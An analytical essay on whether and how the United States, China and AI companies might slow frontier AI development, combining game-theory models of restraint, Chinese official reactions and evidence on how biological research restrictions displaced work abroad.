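Outsiders cannot easily verify that a company has delayed training, because only the company knows when it would otherwise have started. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for embedded evaluators, are effective only because serious government penalties back them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also points to Anthropic's commercial interest, since the company was leading the race while preparing to sell shares to the public. The blogger thezvi writes that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised because the laboratories have trade secrets to protect.

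The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questions the evaluators' independence. METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic is also paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to serve as an evaluator.

Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, and the second essay answers much of this objection by calling for outside tests that could block a model. The AI Futures Project proposes that auditors check how companies use their computing power, and thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh. These proposals depend on a future law, and until Congress passes one, the six-week delay depends on Anthropic's word.

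A different complaint concerns pairing restraint with chip controls, which Beijing resents. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. The New Indian Express cites a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake. This ends when the follower comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, China can also retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, and American data centres depend on Chinese components.

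Anthropic argues in its May paper that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if the United States has defended its advantage in computing power. That prediction is untested. A simpler defence of the chip controls is that a country needs a lead to slow down alone without falling behind, and the American lead comes mainly from chips. The controls can therefore make it easier for the United States to slow down, even if they make China less willing to do the same.

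Anthropic's own steps are also short. Its 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, and its six-week delay leaves every competitor free to carry on. Amodei argues that six weeks is a lot for a company whose American competitors are rarely more than a few months behind. The delay may therefore use up much of Anthropic's lead, but that does not show how far it slows the field. Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. If a waiting period bound every American frontier company, each would lose less ground to the others and the country's progress would slow more.

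## The case for restraint only by agreement

Some people accept that racing is dangerous but still don't want their own country to slow down first. They would support restraint if an agreement bound every serious rival at once. The prisoner's dilemma does not fit this view, because in that game a country does better by racing even when it is certain its rival will hold back.

### The stag hunt

Racing may endanger the racer, which could lose control of its own AI or frighten its rival into an attack. Suppose that this risk lowers the lone racer's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma from 4 to 2 and that the other payoffs stay as they were:

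| | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B restrains itself, A now gets more by doing the same (3) than by racing (2). If B races, A still gets more by racing (1) than by showing restraint (0). Each country should do whatever it expects the other to do, so the game can settle on mutual restraint or on a race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone.

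Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain itself. Restraint is worth 3p to A on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is the better choice when 3p is greater than 1 + p, that is, when p is above 50 percent. A government that puts the chance at 60 percent should hold back, while one with the same fears that puts it at 40 percent should race.

The trust required rises quickly as racing alone becomes more rewarding. If a country that races alone gets T, restraint is the better choice only when p, the probability that the rival also restrains itself, is above 1/(4 − T). That threshold is 67 percent when T is 2.5 and 91 percent when T is 2.9. Once T reaches 3, restraint is never the better choice. The threshold also rises if being left behind is worse. With T back at 2, a country that gets −3 instead of 0 when it restrains itself alone needs to be 80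 percent sure that its rival will show restraint too.

In Rousseau's parable, the rabbit is worth the same whatever the other hunters do, so T equals 1 and a one-third chance of cooperation is enough. Gain-of-function research on viruses is closer to this case than AI is, since a laboratory gains little by being the only one to do it. This may help explain why influenza researchers from several countries could agree on a pause in 2012 without a treaty.

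Babic and Wong (2026), two scholars at the University of Hong Kong, apply the stag hunt to the United States and China in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*. They argue that "race" is the wrong word because one country's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it. Anyone can run DeepSeek's openly licensed models, for example. The stag, or shared prize, is the benefit of trading in AI and of avoiding dangerous mistakes together. Their argument supports cooperation in general but doesn't show that anyone should slow down. It also fits commerce better than war, because two rivals cannot both have a military lead.

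### When a moratorium suits both states

The payoffs above are invented. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, derive theirs from the risk of losing control. Their model has two states that could build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at virtually all economically relevant work. Each state chooses to race or to pause, and it scores:

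- 1 if it builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it
- 1 − W if its rival does so, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1 (winner takes all)
- −C if whichever state wins loses control, a disaster that hits both

In this model, a state that wins by racing loses control 15 percent of the time, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that wins after pausing never loses control, but pausing slows it down. If the two states are equally capable and W is 1, a state that races beats a pausing rival about 82 percent of the time. If both pause, one of them still eventually builds superintelligence safely, so the moratorium is a delay for safety work.

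By the paper's formulas, two equal states should behave as follows when W is 1:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Best choice for each state |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 2 | Pause if the rival is more than 79% likely to pause |
| 3 | Pause if the rival is more than 48% likely to pause |
| 5 | Pause if the rival is more than 20% likely to pause |
| 10 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

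The game is a stag hunt when C lies between about 1.6 and 8.9. The upper limit is high because pausing alone lowers the probability of disaster only from 15 to about 12 percent, while cutting the state's own chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent. Much of the danger remains because the rival will probably win and may lose control. A mutual pause removes the danger and leaves each state with a 50 percent chance of winning.

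A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If W is 0.7, a state should join a pause once C is above 0.8. Uncertainty about what it would take to build superintelligence also makes restraint easier, because sprinting is then less likely to decide who wins.

States find it harder to agree when one is ahead. Suppose that the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both raced or both paused. The leader should pause once C is above about 1.4, even if the follower races. The follower should pause too only once C is above about 3.6, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Between those two values the leader pauses and the follower races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". A wider lead therefore makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing, so tighter chip controls could make China less willing to pause.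 The leader could offset this by guaranteeing the follower a share of the benefits. If that lowered W to 0.7, the follower would pause at a C of about 2.2.

Nobody knows the size of C, so governments act on what they believe it is. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising. They point to open letters by researchers, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that several governments then set up. Most of this evidence comes from Western countries, and it predates Trump calling the warnings a hoax. The model also gives both states the same C and leaves out the problem of checking compliance, which Roussel and colleagues acknowledge could defeat a moratorium that both sides wanted. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

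The model also leaves out states that would prefer disaster to losing the race, because it always scores a disaster below 0 and never scores a safe loss below 0. Some officials might have that preference. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that the reasoning behind the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

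### Whether governments believe in the danger

Besides war and loss of control, Katzke and Futerman warn in *The Manhattan Trap* that winning the race could endanger the winner's own democracy, because whoever controlled the superintelligence at home would have few checks on their power. They address people who want to win. They start from the usual reason to race, the belief that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and conclude that a government that holds this belief should prefer mutual restraint.

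The argument does not apply to a government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. They think this skepticism makes a preventive war less likely but also leads states to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, such a government races because it sees no disaster to avoid.

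Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they suspect that American companies have promoted the idea partly for their own benefit. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki 2025) describes a meeting in Tokyo where a Chinese AI expert made the same point but noted that the largest Chinese companies are pursuing AGI. Alibaba is one of them, and Roussel and colleagues report that its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

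If Beijing has no plan to build superintelligence, China would give up little by promising not to build it, and Washington could consider Chinese restraint fairly likely. But such a promise would be hard to turn into rules, because a limit on frontier training would slow the ordinary commercial AI that Beijing does want. Officials who don't fear superintelligence have little reason to accept that.

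Some safety measures need no agreement between countries. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state benefits if its rival loses control of an AI system, so a country that solves a safety problem has a reason to publish the solution. Even someone who refuses to slow down alone can support publishing it.

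### China's stated position

Xi Jinping set out China's official view at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He called for a "just and equitable" system of global AI governance (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*) and said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" (DW, 2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wants all countries to share and govern the technology, and it lists safety and "controllability" among China's principles. Xi returned to the theme of control at the White House in September, when he said that AI must stay "always under human control" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*).

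The Foreign Ministry answered Amodei's first essay on 14 September. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) gives a fuller account of the remarks, in which Guo also called for "open and inclusive development". The Insider, a Russian news site, reported that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in an official journal that some countries use national security as a pretext to restrict access to advanced technology. ABC News reported that Chen also wanted China to speed up its system for managing AI risks.

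On 9 September, three days before Amodei published his essay, the Commerce Ministry made a statement about distillation, as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows. It used almost the same words as the charge of American "technological hegemony" that Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, presents as a reply to the essay.

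None of these officials endorsed a slowdown. "Open and inclusive development" means wider access to AI, including for poorer countries, and chip controls are an obvious obstacle to it. But Chinese officials are closer to Amodei than to Trump on the danger of AI. On the day Guo spoke, China's standards agency published an updated safety framework, drafted under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The framework describes a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement" and states that AI might develop faster than people can anticipate or control, according to The Business Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

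State-run newspapers were harsher about the American companies' motives. A China Daily editorial of 14 September called their position a "coordinated play" to blunt China's progress, win favourable policy at home and keep investors keen, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The editorial added that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global." This is partly unfair, because the last stage of Amodei's plan is an agreement with China. China Daily's complaint about the order of the steps is fairer, since American companies would write the rules before anyone invited China to join. The editorial also said that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

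Global Times published similar views from Chinese commentators. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that American firms "all want others to slow down while they keep running" and predicted that no company would do it. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) cited the companies' growing computing power and new models as evidence. In November, Anthropic announced a short delay to its next training run, which counts against Ma's prediction.

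The strongest Chinese objection is to combining a slowdown with chip controls. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator whom Stan quotes, said that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. If both countries slow down equally, the gap between them stays the same, but if the follower also lacks chips, the gap grows. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, a US think tank, described Beijing's question to ABC News: if Washington restricts China's access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

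That objection is compatible with concern about safety, which several prominent Chinese scientists share. In March 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, met Western researchers in Beijing. Together with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, they called for "red lines", including a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai contains the more general demand that AI "must always remain a tool that serves people".

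### An offer or an excuse

Neither government has publicly promised to stop if the other does. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, Khaleej Times reported. That could mean a freeze, but his other remarks make it more likely that he wanted no new limits. Johnson and Bessent say America can't pause because China won't, and neither followed this with a proposal to Beijing. Chinese officials ask for joint governance without naming anything China would stop.

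A country's promise to stop if its rival stops would be weak evidence that it meant to. In the stag hunt above, a country that intends to race gets 2 if its rival restrains itself and 1 if it doesn't, so it has a reason to encourage restraint in others and would make the same promise as a country that meant it. A country's failure to restrain itself is also weak evidence of what it wants. A government that wants mutual restraint but thinks its rival only 40 percent likely to comply will race, just as a government that never wanted restraint will.

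A serious offer would name the activity that would stop, the date it would stop and the means of checking. By that standard, both governments are avoiding a decision. They may have good reasons, since a leader who named terms would face critics at home and might see the rival accept the concession without giving anything in return. But a government could do some of the preparation without conceding anything, for example by publishing the level of capability at which it would want a joint pause.

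Insisting on an agreement also makes sense only for someone with a moderate fear of disaster. In the model with equal rivals, a state whose C is below 1.6 would break any agreement it signed, and one whose C is above 8.9 should hold back even without an agreement. Someone who thinks losing control would probably cause human extinction, and weighs that loss accordingly, needs another reason to refuse to go first. One possible reason is that pausing alone would make the rival race harder, which the model does not allow for.

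Rivals who distrust each other could begin with a pause of a few weeks and renew it only if both had kept to it. A country whose rival cheated would then lose weeks instead of years. If both countries could see whether the other had stopped, each renewal would also be better evidence of the other's intentions than a speech.

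## Whether biological research moved when one country restricted it

When a government restricts a kind of research, some of the work moves abroad, but in the best-documented biological cases few scientists or projects are known to have moved. Researchers more often switched to a neighbouring subject, found other money at home, or did the restricted part with a foreign partner. Four cases have enough evidence to judge: gene editing after 2012, American stem cell research after 2001, genetically modified crops in Europe, and the American pause on funding some gain-of-function research from 2014 to 2017. None of them gives a full displacement rate, because most researchers studying them could not count both the work lost at home and the work gained abroad.

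### Gene editing after 2012

O'Brien-Udry and Pratt tracked where gene scientists worked using about 120,000 papers on genetic engineering from 2002 to 2021. Their study appeared in International Studies Quarterly in 2025, according to the University of Illinois, but the figures here come from the October 2024 manuscript. The researchers took each author's institution as that person's place of work, so a scientist who published from Japan and later from Britain counted as having moved. This gave them 262,377 employment records for more than 100,000 researchers, and about 71,000 of the records (27 percent) involved crossing a border.

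The study combined three earlier surveys of national rules to score 39 countries for strictness, from −2.1 for the loosest to 3.3 for the strictest. CRISPR arrived in 2012 and soon made editing much cheaper. By 2019, a template that cost $1,000 to design with rival methods cost $65 with CRISPR. If researchers respond more to rules when they have more to gain from the work, the gap in strictness between two countries should have influenced moves between them more after 2012 than before. The comparison controlled for national income, research spending, patents and the quality of universities, and its most demanding version also controlled for any permanent characteristics of each pair of countries.

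The difference in strictness between countries mattered slightly more after 2012. For each point by which the destination was stricter than the country of origin, about 0.03 fewer researchers a year moved between the two. Added up over all destinations, this effect meant that Germany, one of the strictest countries, lost about 31 gene-editing researchers between 2012 and 2019, or roughly four a year.

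To check whether loosely regulated countries had become more attractive to all scientists, O'Brien-Udry and Pratt repeated the analysis for researchers on mental health and eating disorders, whom gene-editing rules do not affect. They found no significant change after 2012. This is somewhat reassuring, but the margin of error was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for gene scientists.

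The figure of 31 may also be too low. The strictness scores mainly measure rules on human embryos and gene therapy, but a search for "genetic engineering" also finds people who work on yeast or maize. These rules don't affect such people, so including them dilutes the result. The German Act dates from 1990, so a scientist determined to experiment on embryos had two decades to leave or change subject before CRISPR existed, but the estimate covers only the extra departures after 2012.

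The figure is also only the numerator of a displacement rate. If German rules stopped the work of 100 researchers and 31 of them went abroad to do it, the rate would be 31 percent. If the rules stopped the work of 1,000 and the same 31 left, it would be about 3 percent. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt found that strict countries had fewer gene-editing patent applications after 2012 and, less certainly, fewer registered clinical trials. Those declines are within the strict countries, so we cannot tell whether the missing trials took place somewhere else or not at all.

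The study also provides some evidence about the risk ratio. Journals had retracted 121 of the gene-editing papers, and countries with looser rules tended to have more retractions. But journals retract papers for honest mistakes as well as misconduct, and a loosely regulated country that publishes a lot, as the United States does, will have more retractions for that reason alone. When O'Brien-Udry and Pratt looked at the proportion of papers retracted, the link was weaker and no longer statistically significant. I count this as slight support for a risk ratio above one.

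Research that moves abroad can also cause trouble for the country it left. In July 2020 O'Brien-Udry and Pratt ran an online survey experiment on 1,075 Americans (the appendix table of results lists nearly 1,200). Everyone read a short explanation of gene editing. Some then read an invented news story, set in the United States, Britain or China, in which scientists had deleted cancer-linked genes from a group of infants. The story was modelled on the Chinese case of 2018. All respondents then rated their agreement with four statements on a scale from 0 to 10.

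| Statement | US scandal | UK scandal | China scandal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The US government should fund gene-editing research | −0.55 | −0.64 | −0.91 |
| US patients should have access to gene-editing treatments | −0.52 | −0.37 | −0.82 |
| Most US scientists work safely and responsibly | −0.38 | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.45 |
| US research should be more strictly regulated | no significant change | no significant change | no significant change |

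The effects of domestic and foreign scandals did not differ significantly, so a country that drives risky work into a laxer one may later see its own public turn against the careful research it still allows. Demand for stricter rules didn't rise, perhaps because it was already high. The experiment measured opinions minutes after people read a story, so it cannot show how long the effects last.

### American stem cells after 2001

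Human embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old and can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. Making a new line, a culture that keeps renewing itself, involved destroying an embryo. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research on existing lines, but not the creation of new lines or any work on them. The policy did not limit state or private funding, but a laboratory that used both existing and new lines had to keep the two operations physically separate.

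This was a mild funding rule, and Bush was the first president to pay for such research. But scientists had expected more because the previous administration had invited grant proposals without these conditions. Mouse cells had also contaminated most of the older lines, which made them a poor basis for treatments.

To estimate the damage, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted the later papers that cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells, separately for American and foreign authors. They did the same for 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that was also a breakthrough of 1998 but that no government restricted. If citations by American authors fell relative to those by foreign authors in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy is the most likely reason.

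In 2001, American follow-up work fell to about half of what the comparison predicted, relative to foreign work. It was 59 percent below the prediction in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent below on average from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. Over the whole period, the shortfall averaged 35 to 40 percent. The 2001 fall came partly before the policy, and Furman and colleagues attributed it to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, when the new administration froze pending grant proposals.

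Rich universities recovered soonest. The shortfall averaged 33 percent at the top 25 American universities, which had almost caught up after 2003, and 46 percent elsewhere. Harvard, for example, set up a stem cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped only in 2001. State money cannot explain the start of the recovery, since no state handed out grants until New Jersey did in December 2005.

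None of this tells us how much research moved, because Furman and colleagues measured American output relative to foreign output. Suppose that without the policy American laboratories would have written 34 of every 100 follow-up papers and foreign ones 66. Two very different stories would then produce the 41 percent relative decline that they found on average for 2002 to 2007:

| | American papers | Foreign papers | World total |
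| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the policy | 34 | 66 | 100 |
| Nothing moves (displacement rate 0%) | 20 | 66 | 86 |
| Everything moves (displacement rate 100%) | 23 | 77 | 100 |

The world total falls by 14 papers in the second row and stays the same in the third. A drop in a country's share can't show whether its research went abroad, though it is often cited as proof.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, doubt that there was much of a loss in the first place. They counted all 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells that they could find up to 2010 and compared each country's share with its share in two neighbouring fields:

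| Share of world papers | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with restrictive rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| Germany (restrictive) | 4% | 8% | 7% |
| Israel (flexible) | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| China (flexible) | 6% | 11% | 13% |

They concluded that the American policy had no significant effect on the total. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Only 42 papers appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so the later years, when American laboratories had recovered, dominate a count that runs to 2010. Both papers describe an early lag. They differ mostly in how much weight they give those early years, and in whether they count papers that cite the founding work or all papers on the subject.

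The table shows a sharper contrast between the United States and the countries with restrictive rules, which included Germany, France, Italy and Japan. Their share in embryonic stem cells was less than half their share in the neighbouring fields. Many of them restricted the research itself, while the United States had only withheld some public money. Germany's shortfall of three or four percentage points comes to roughly 55 to 75 papers over the period. It could have arisen without many scientists leaving, because a biologist in Munich could work on adult or animal stem cells instead. Furman and colleagues thought this switch so easy that they decided against using other stem cell research as their main comparison.

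Loose rules were not enough to attract the work either. China's rules were flexible, yet its share in this field was about half of its share in the others. An earlier analysis by Aaron Levine, a policy scholar, had, however, listed China among the countries with unusually large shares, along with Britain, Israel, Singapore and Australia. Georgia Tech's *Public Funding Impacts Progress of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* credits public research money as well as supportive policies.

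The best evidence of displacement concerns the making of new stem cell lines, the one activity that Bush's policy had singled out. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell*, sorted 993 papers by subject. The American share of papers on deriving new lines fell from 25 percent in 1998–2001 to 14 percent in 2002–2005. Over the same periods, the American share of papers on how the cells develop into other types, research that could continue with the approved lines, rose from 25 to 32 percent. China and Britain each gained about 17 percentage points in derivation, and South Korea gained 8. Only 94 papers in the whole decade dealt with derivation, so a few papers could change these percentages substantially.

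Some of that foreign growth was probably a response to the American policy. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people described the field as a strategic opportunity because the United States and others were holding back. Projects started for that reason would count towards the displacement rate. Others would not, since Britain, Israel and several Asian countries were also building up the field for their own reasons.

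Much of the American response was to work with scientists abroad. Almost 30 percent of American papers on embryonic stem cells had a foreign co-author, and Americans worked with colleagues in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with those in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in neighbouring fields. *An International Gap in Human ES Cell Research* describes an early sample of 132 papers, of which only 19 used or created lines that the federal government had not approved. Much of that work took place abroad or in international teams. Such a joint project doesn't fit neatly into either half of the displacement rate, because the American scientist stays at home and the restricted step happens elsewhere.

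Few scientists seem to have emigrated. The stem cell scientist Roger Pedersen left San Francisco for Britain, but he had decided to go before Bush announced the policy. Levine surveyed American scientists for a 2006 article, which California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) excerpted. Stem cell researchers were 5.3 times as likely as other medical researchers to have had a job offer from abroad in the past year, according to Capitol Weekly's *study sees stem cell gold rush*. The figure is for offers rather than moves, and many of the scientists were considering California. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that permissive policies predicted which countries scientists preferred, but that China appealed mostly to American researchers of Chinese origin.

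California became a destination because its voters had approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004, in response to the federal limits. *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* reports that the state then produced 20 percent more stem cell papers than a statistically constructed comparison state. Vakili and colleagues found that states that started funding the research early pulled ahead after about 2007, while output fell in states that never funded it. Much of the displacement therefore happened inside the United States, and the rate as defined here does not count it. Bush's stated worry was the ethics of creating embryos for research. A policy that aims only to keep taxpayers' money out of such work can succeed even if the work continues in Boston with a donor's money.

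### Modified crops in Europe

The European case is different because the rules affected what farmers could grow and sell, as well as what scientists could test. After the EU stopped approving new modified crops in 1998, field trial notifications from companies and institutes fell from roughly 250 a year to about 60 within a few years. In a survey for the European Commission, published in 2003, 61 percent of private-sector respondents said they had cancelled projects on modified organisms in the previous four years, mainly because of unclear law and an uncertain market.

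If all of those trials had moved, other countries would have gained about 190 a year. The United States was the obvious destination. Its regulators cleared around 1,000 field releases a year in the late 1990s and 1,194 in 2002, a rise about as large as full displacement would have produced. But the American figure then fell back to an average of around 800 a year, while Europe's stayed low, so it looks as if most of the missing European trials never took place. This inference is rough because companies run trials in many other countries and one notification can cover several sites.

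Company moves are easier to see. In January 2012 the German chemical firm BASF said it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Limburgerhof in Germany to Raleigh, North Carolina, and cut about 140 jobs in Europe. It said many European consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept the technology. BASF kept developing crops for the Americas and Asia, and this work either moved or was already there. It stopped developing crops meant only for European farmers, such as a modified starch potato, and nobody elsewhere had a reason to take those up. In 2013 the American seed company Monsanto withdrew most of its applications to grow new modified crops in the EU but kept seeking permission to import them.

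Europe buys about 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, chiefly for animal feed and mostly from countries where nearly all soybeans are genetically modified. For most of the past two decades, its own farmers have grown only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, nearly all of it in Spain and Portugal. Europe already imported most of its soybeans before modified ones existed, so most of this trade isn't displacement in the strict sense, though people often cite it as a case of a ban that moved production abroad. The imports shifted to modified soybeans when American and Argentine farmers changed their seed.

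Romania comes closer to a real test. Its farmers grew modified soybeans until 2007, when the country joined the EU and they had to stop because the EU had not approved the crop for cultivation. The soybean area shrank by more than half within two years. The rule cut domestic production, and imported feed, much of it modified, could fill the gap, but subsidy changes and bad weather also contributed to the decline.

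Whether this matters depends on what Europe was trying to avoid. Europe's restrictions addressed the worry that modified plants would spread into its countryside, because imported soybean meal does not grow. They did much less for people who objected to the crops' effect on the land, because that land was in Argentina or Brazil.

### The American gain-of-function pause

In October 2014 the White House halted new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The announcement followed several accidents in federal laboratories that summer, including the possible exposure of dozens of workers to live anthrax. The White House also asked scientists with existing grants or private funding to stop these experiments voluntarily while officials weighed the risks.

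Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), later said that the pause had affected 21 projects and that the agency had exempted 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The other 11 were on hold for up to three years. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review by a panel at the health department. By early 2019 the panel had approved two influenza projects, one led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and the other by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam.

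In Fouchier's case, the displacement rate was negative. The United States had been paying for research in the Netherlands, so when it stopped paying, work stopped in Rotterdam as well as in Wisconsin. A country that funds much of a field abroad can shrink the field there too by withdrawing its money, if no other funder replaces it.

Laboratories with other funding could carry on, and some surely did. Chinese scientists had published similar influenza research in 2013, more than a year before the pause. But work already under way doesn't count towards the displacement rate, and nobody appears to have counted foreign projects that began because the Americans had stopped. Only 11 projects were on hold, so if a project abroad is three times as risky as one at home, four new ones would have wiped out the benefit (4 × 3 = 12, against 11).

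The most bitter dispute concerns research that the pause might have covered but did not. In 2014, months before the pause, the NIH awarded a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for work on bat coronaviruses. In 2016 NIH officials reviewed the planned experiments and decided that the pause did not apply, on condition that the researchers report certain results immediately. Critics say the experiments were clearly gain-of-function research. The agency says they did not meet the policy's definition, which covered only work expected to make a virus more dangerous to mammals. In 2024 the health department suspended EcoHealth's federal funding, partly because it had not properly supervised the work in Wuhan. None of this establishes that the grant was connected to the Covid-19 pandemic, whose origin remains in dispute.

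The Wuhan grant gives neither side strong evidence about displacement. That research was already in China, so the pause did not push it there. But the case is some evidence for a high risk ratio, since the American funder had difficulty learning what was happening in a laboratory it was helping to fund.

People also disagree about how much harm the pause did. Some virologists said that it delayed work that could help predict which viruses might start a pandemic. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch replied that such experiments had done very little to prepare anyone for a pandemic. If Lipsitch is right, little was lost by stopping the 11 projects, and even a fairly high displacement rate would not have made the pause a bad idea, provided the work abroad was no more dangerous.

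### What made moving easier

Research moves more easily when its equipment is cheap, as with CRISPR. Laboratories can order the materials by post from Addgene, a non-profit with registered users all over the world. Research that needs a high-containment laboratory for dangerous viruses is much harder to move, because these laboratories take years to build and need a government's permission to open. A virologist who loses a grant therefore has to find an existing laboratory that is willing to take the project.

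Whether staff can move matters less than one would expect, because the work can often move without them. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt describe how, after South Korea tightened its rules on embryo research, Korean scientists used American egg donors for cloning research in Los Angeles, took part in research on repairing embryos in Oregon, and in one case collaborated with researchers in Iran. A count of emigrants would miss this work. In their data, scientists in countries with strict rules seemed to take on more foreign co-authors after 2012, but the increase was not statistically significant.

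Researchers stay where they are when they can find another funder at home. The American stem cell scientists who recovered fastest had money from rich universities or, later, rich states. This helps only when the rule restricts funding. Under a criminal ban such as Germany's, scientists have to change subject or find a partner abroad.

When the profits are large, companies move work towards their customers, who may live under strict rules. BASF went to North Carolina because American farmers would buy its seeds. A gene therapy developer who wants to sell in the United States must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration wherever the trial takes place, and American rules also apply to work abroad funded by the NIH. According to the National Academies' *Human Genome Editing* (2017), 64 percent of the gene therapy trials on record in 2012 involved American investigators or institutions, and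 only 3 percent of all trials were in Asia. Those figures are old, and more first tests now take place in China, but Chinese developers still depend on American and European buyers, which limits how much they can gain by cutting corners.

That limit does not apply when patients travel abroad for treatment. The National Academies warned of "regulatory havens", countries that attract foreign patients with loose rules or none, and of a race to the bottom among governments that want the income. A fertility clinic needs little equipment, can open almost anywhere, and can charge desperate couples a great deal without a foreign regulator's approval. Displacement is therefore likely to be higher for treatments that clinics sell directly to patients than for laboratory research. Because the four cases are mostly about research, they probably understate the displacement of treatments.

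## What would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down

In biology, the worry was that a restriction at home would move the work abroad. Chinese companies already develop AI close to the frontier, so an American slowdown would move little new work to them. If much of their progress comes from American work, they would slow down too, and the displacement rate would be negative.

People often confuse the gap between American and Chinese AI models with the time Chinese developers would need to catch up. The gap is how many months ago the best American models were as good as the best Chinese ones are now. Catch-up time is how long Chinese developers would take to reach the current American level if American progress stopped. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes the first as a backward-looking measure and the second as a forward-looking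 one. They would be equal only if Chinese developers could keep up their speed with nobody ahead of them to learn from.

### How far China trails

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of capability and compares the release dates of models. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap grows between Chinese releases as American models improve, then shrinks when a new Chinese model appears, so a single measurement can be misleading.

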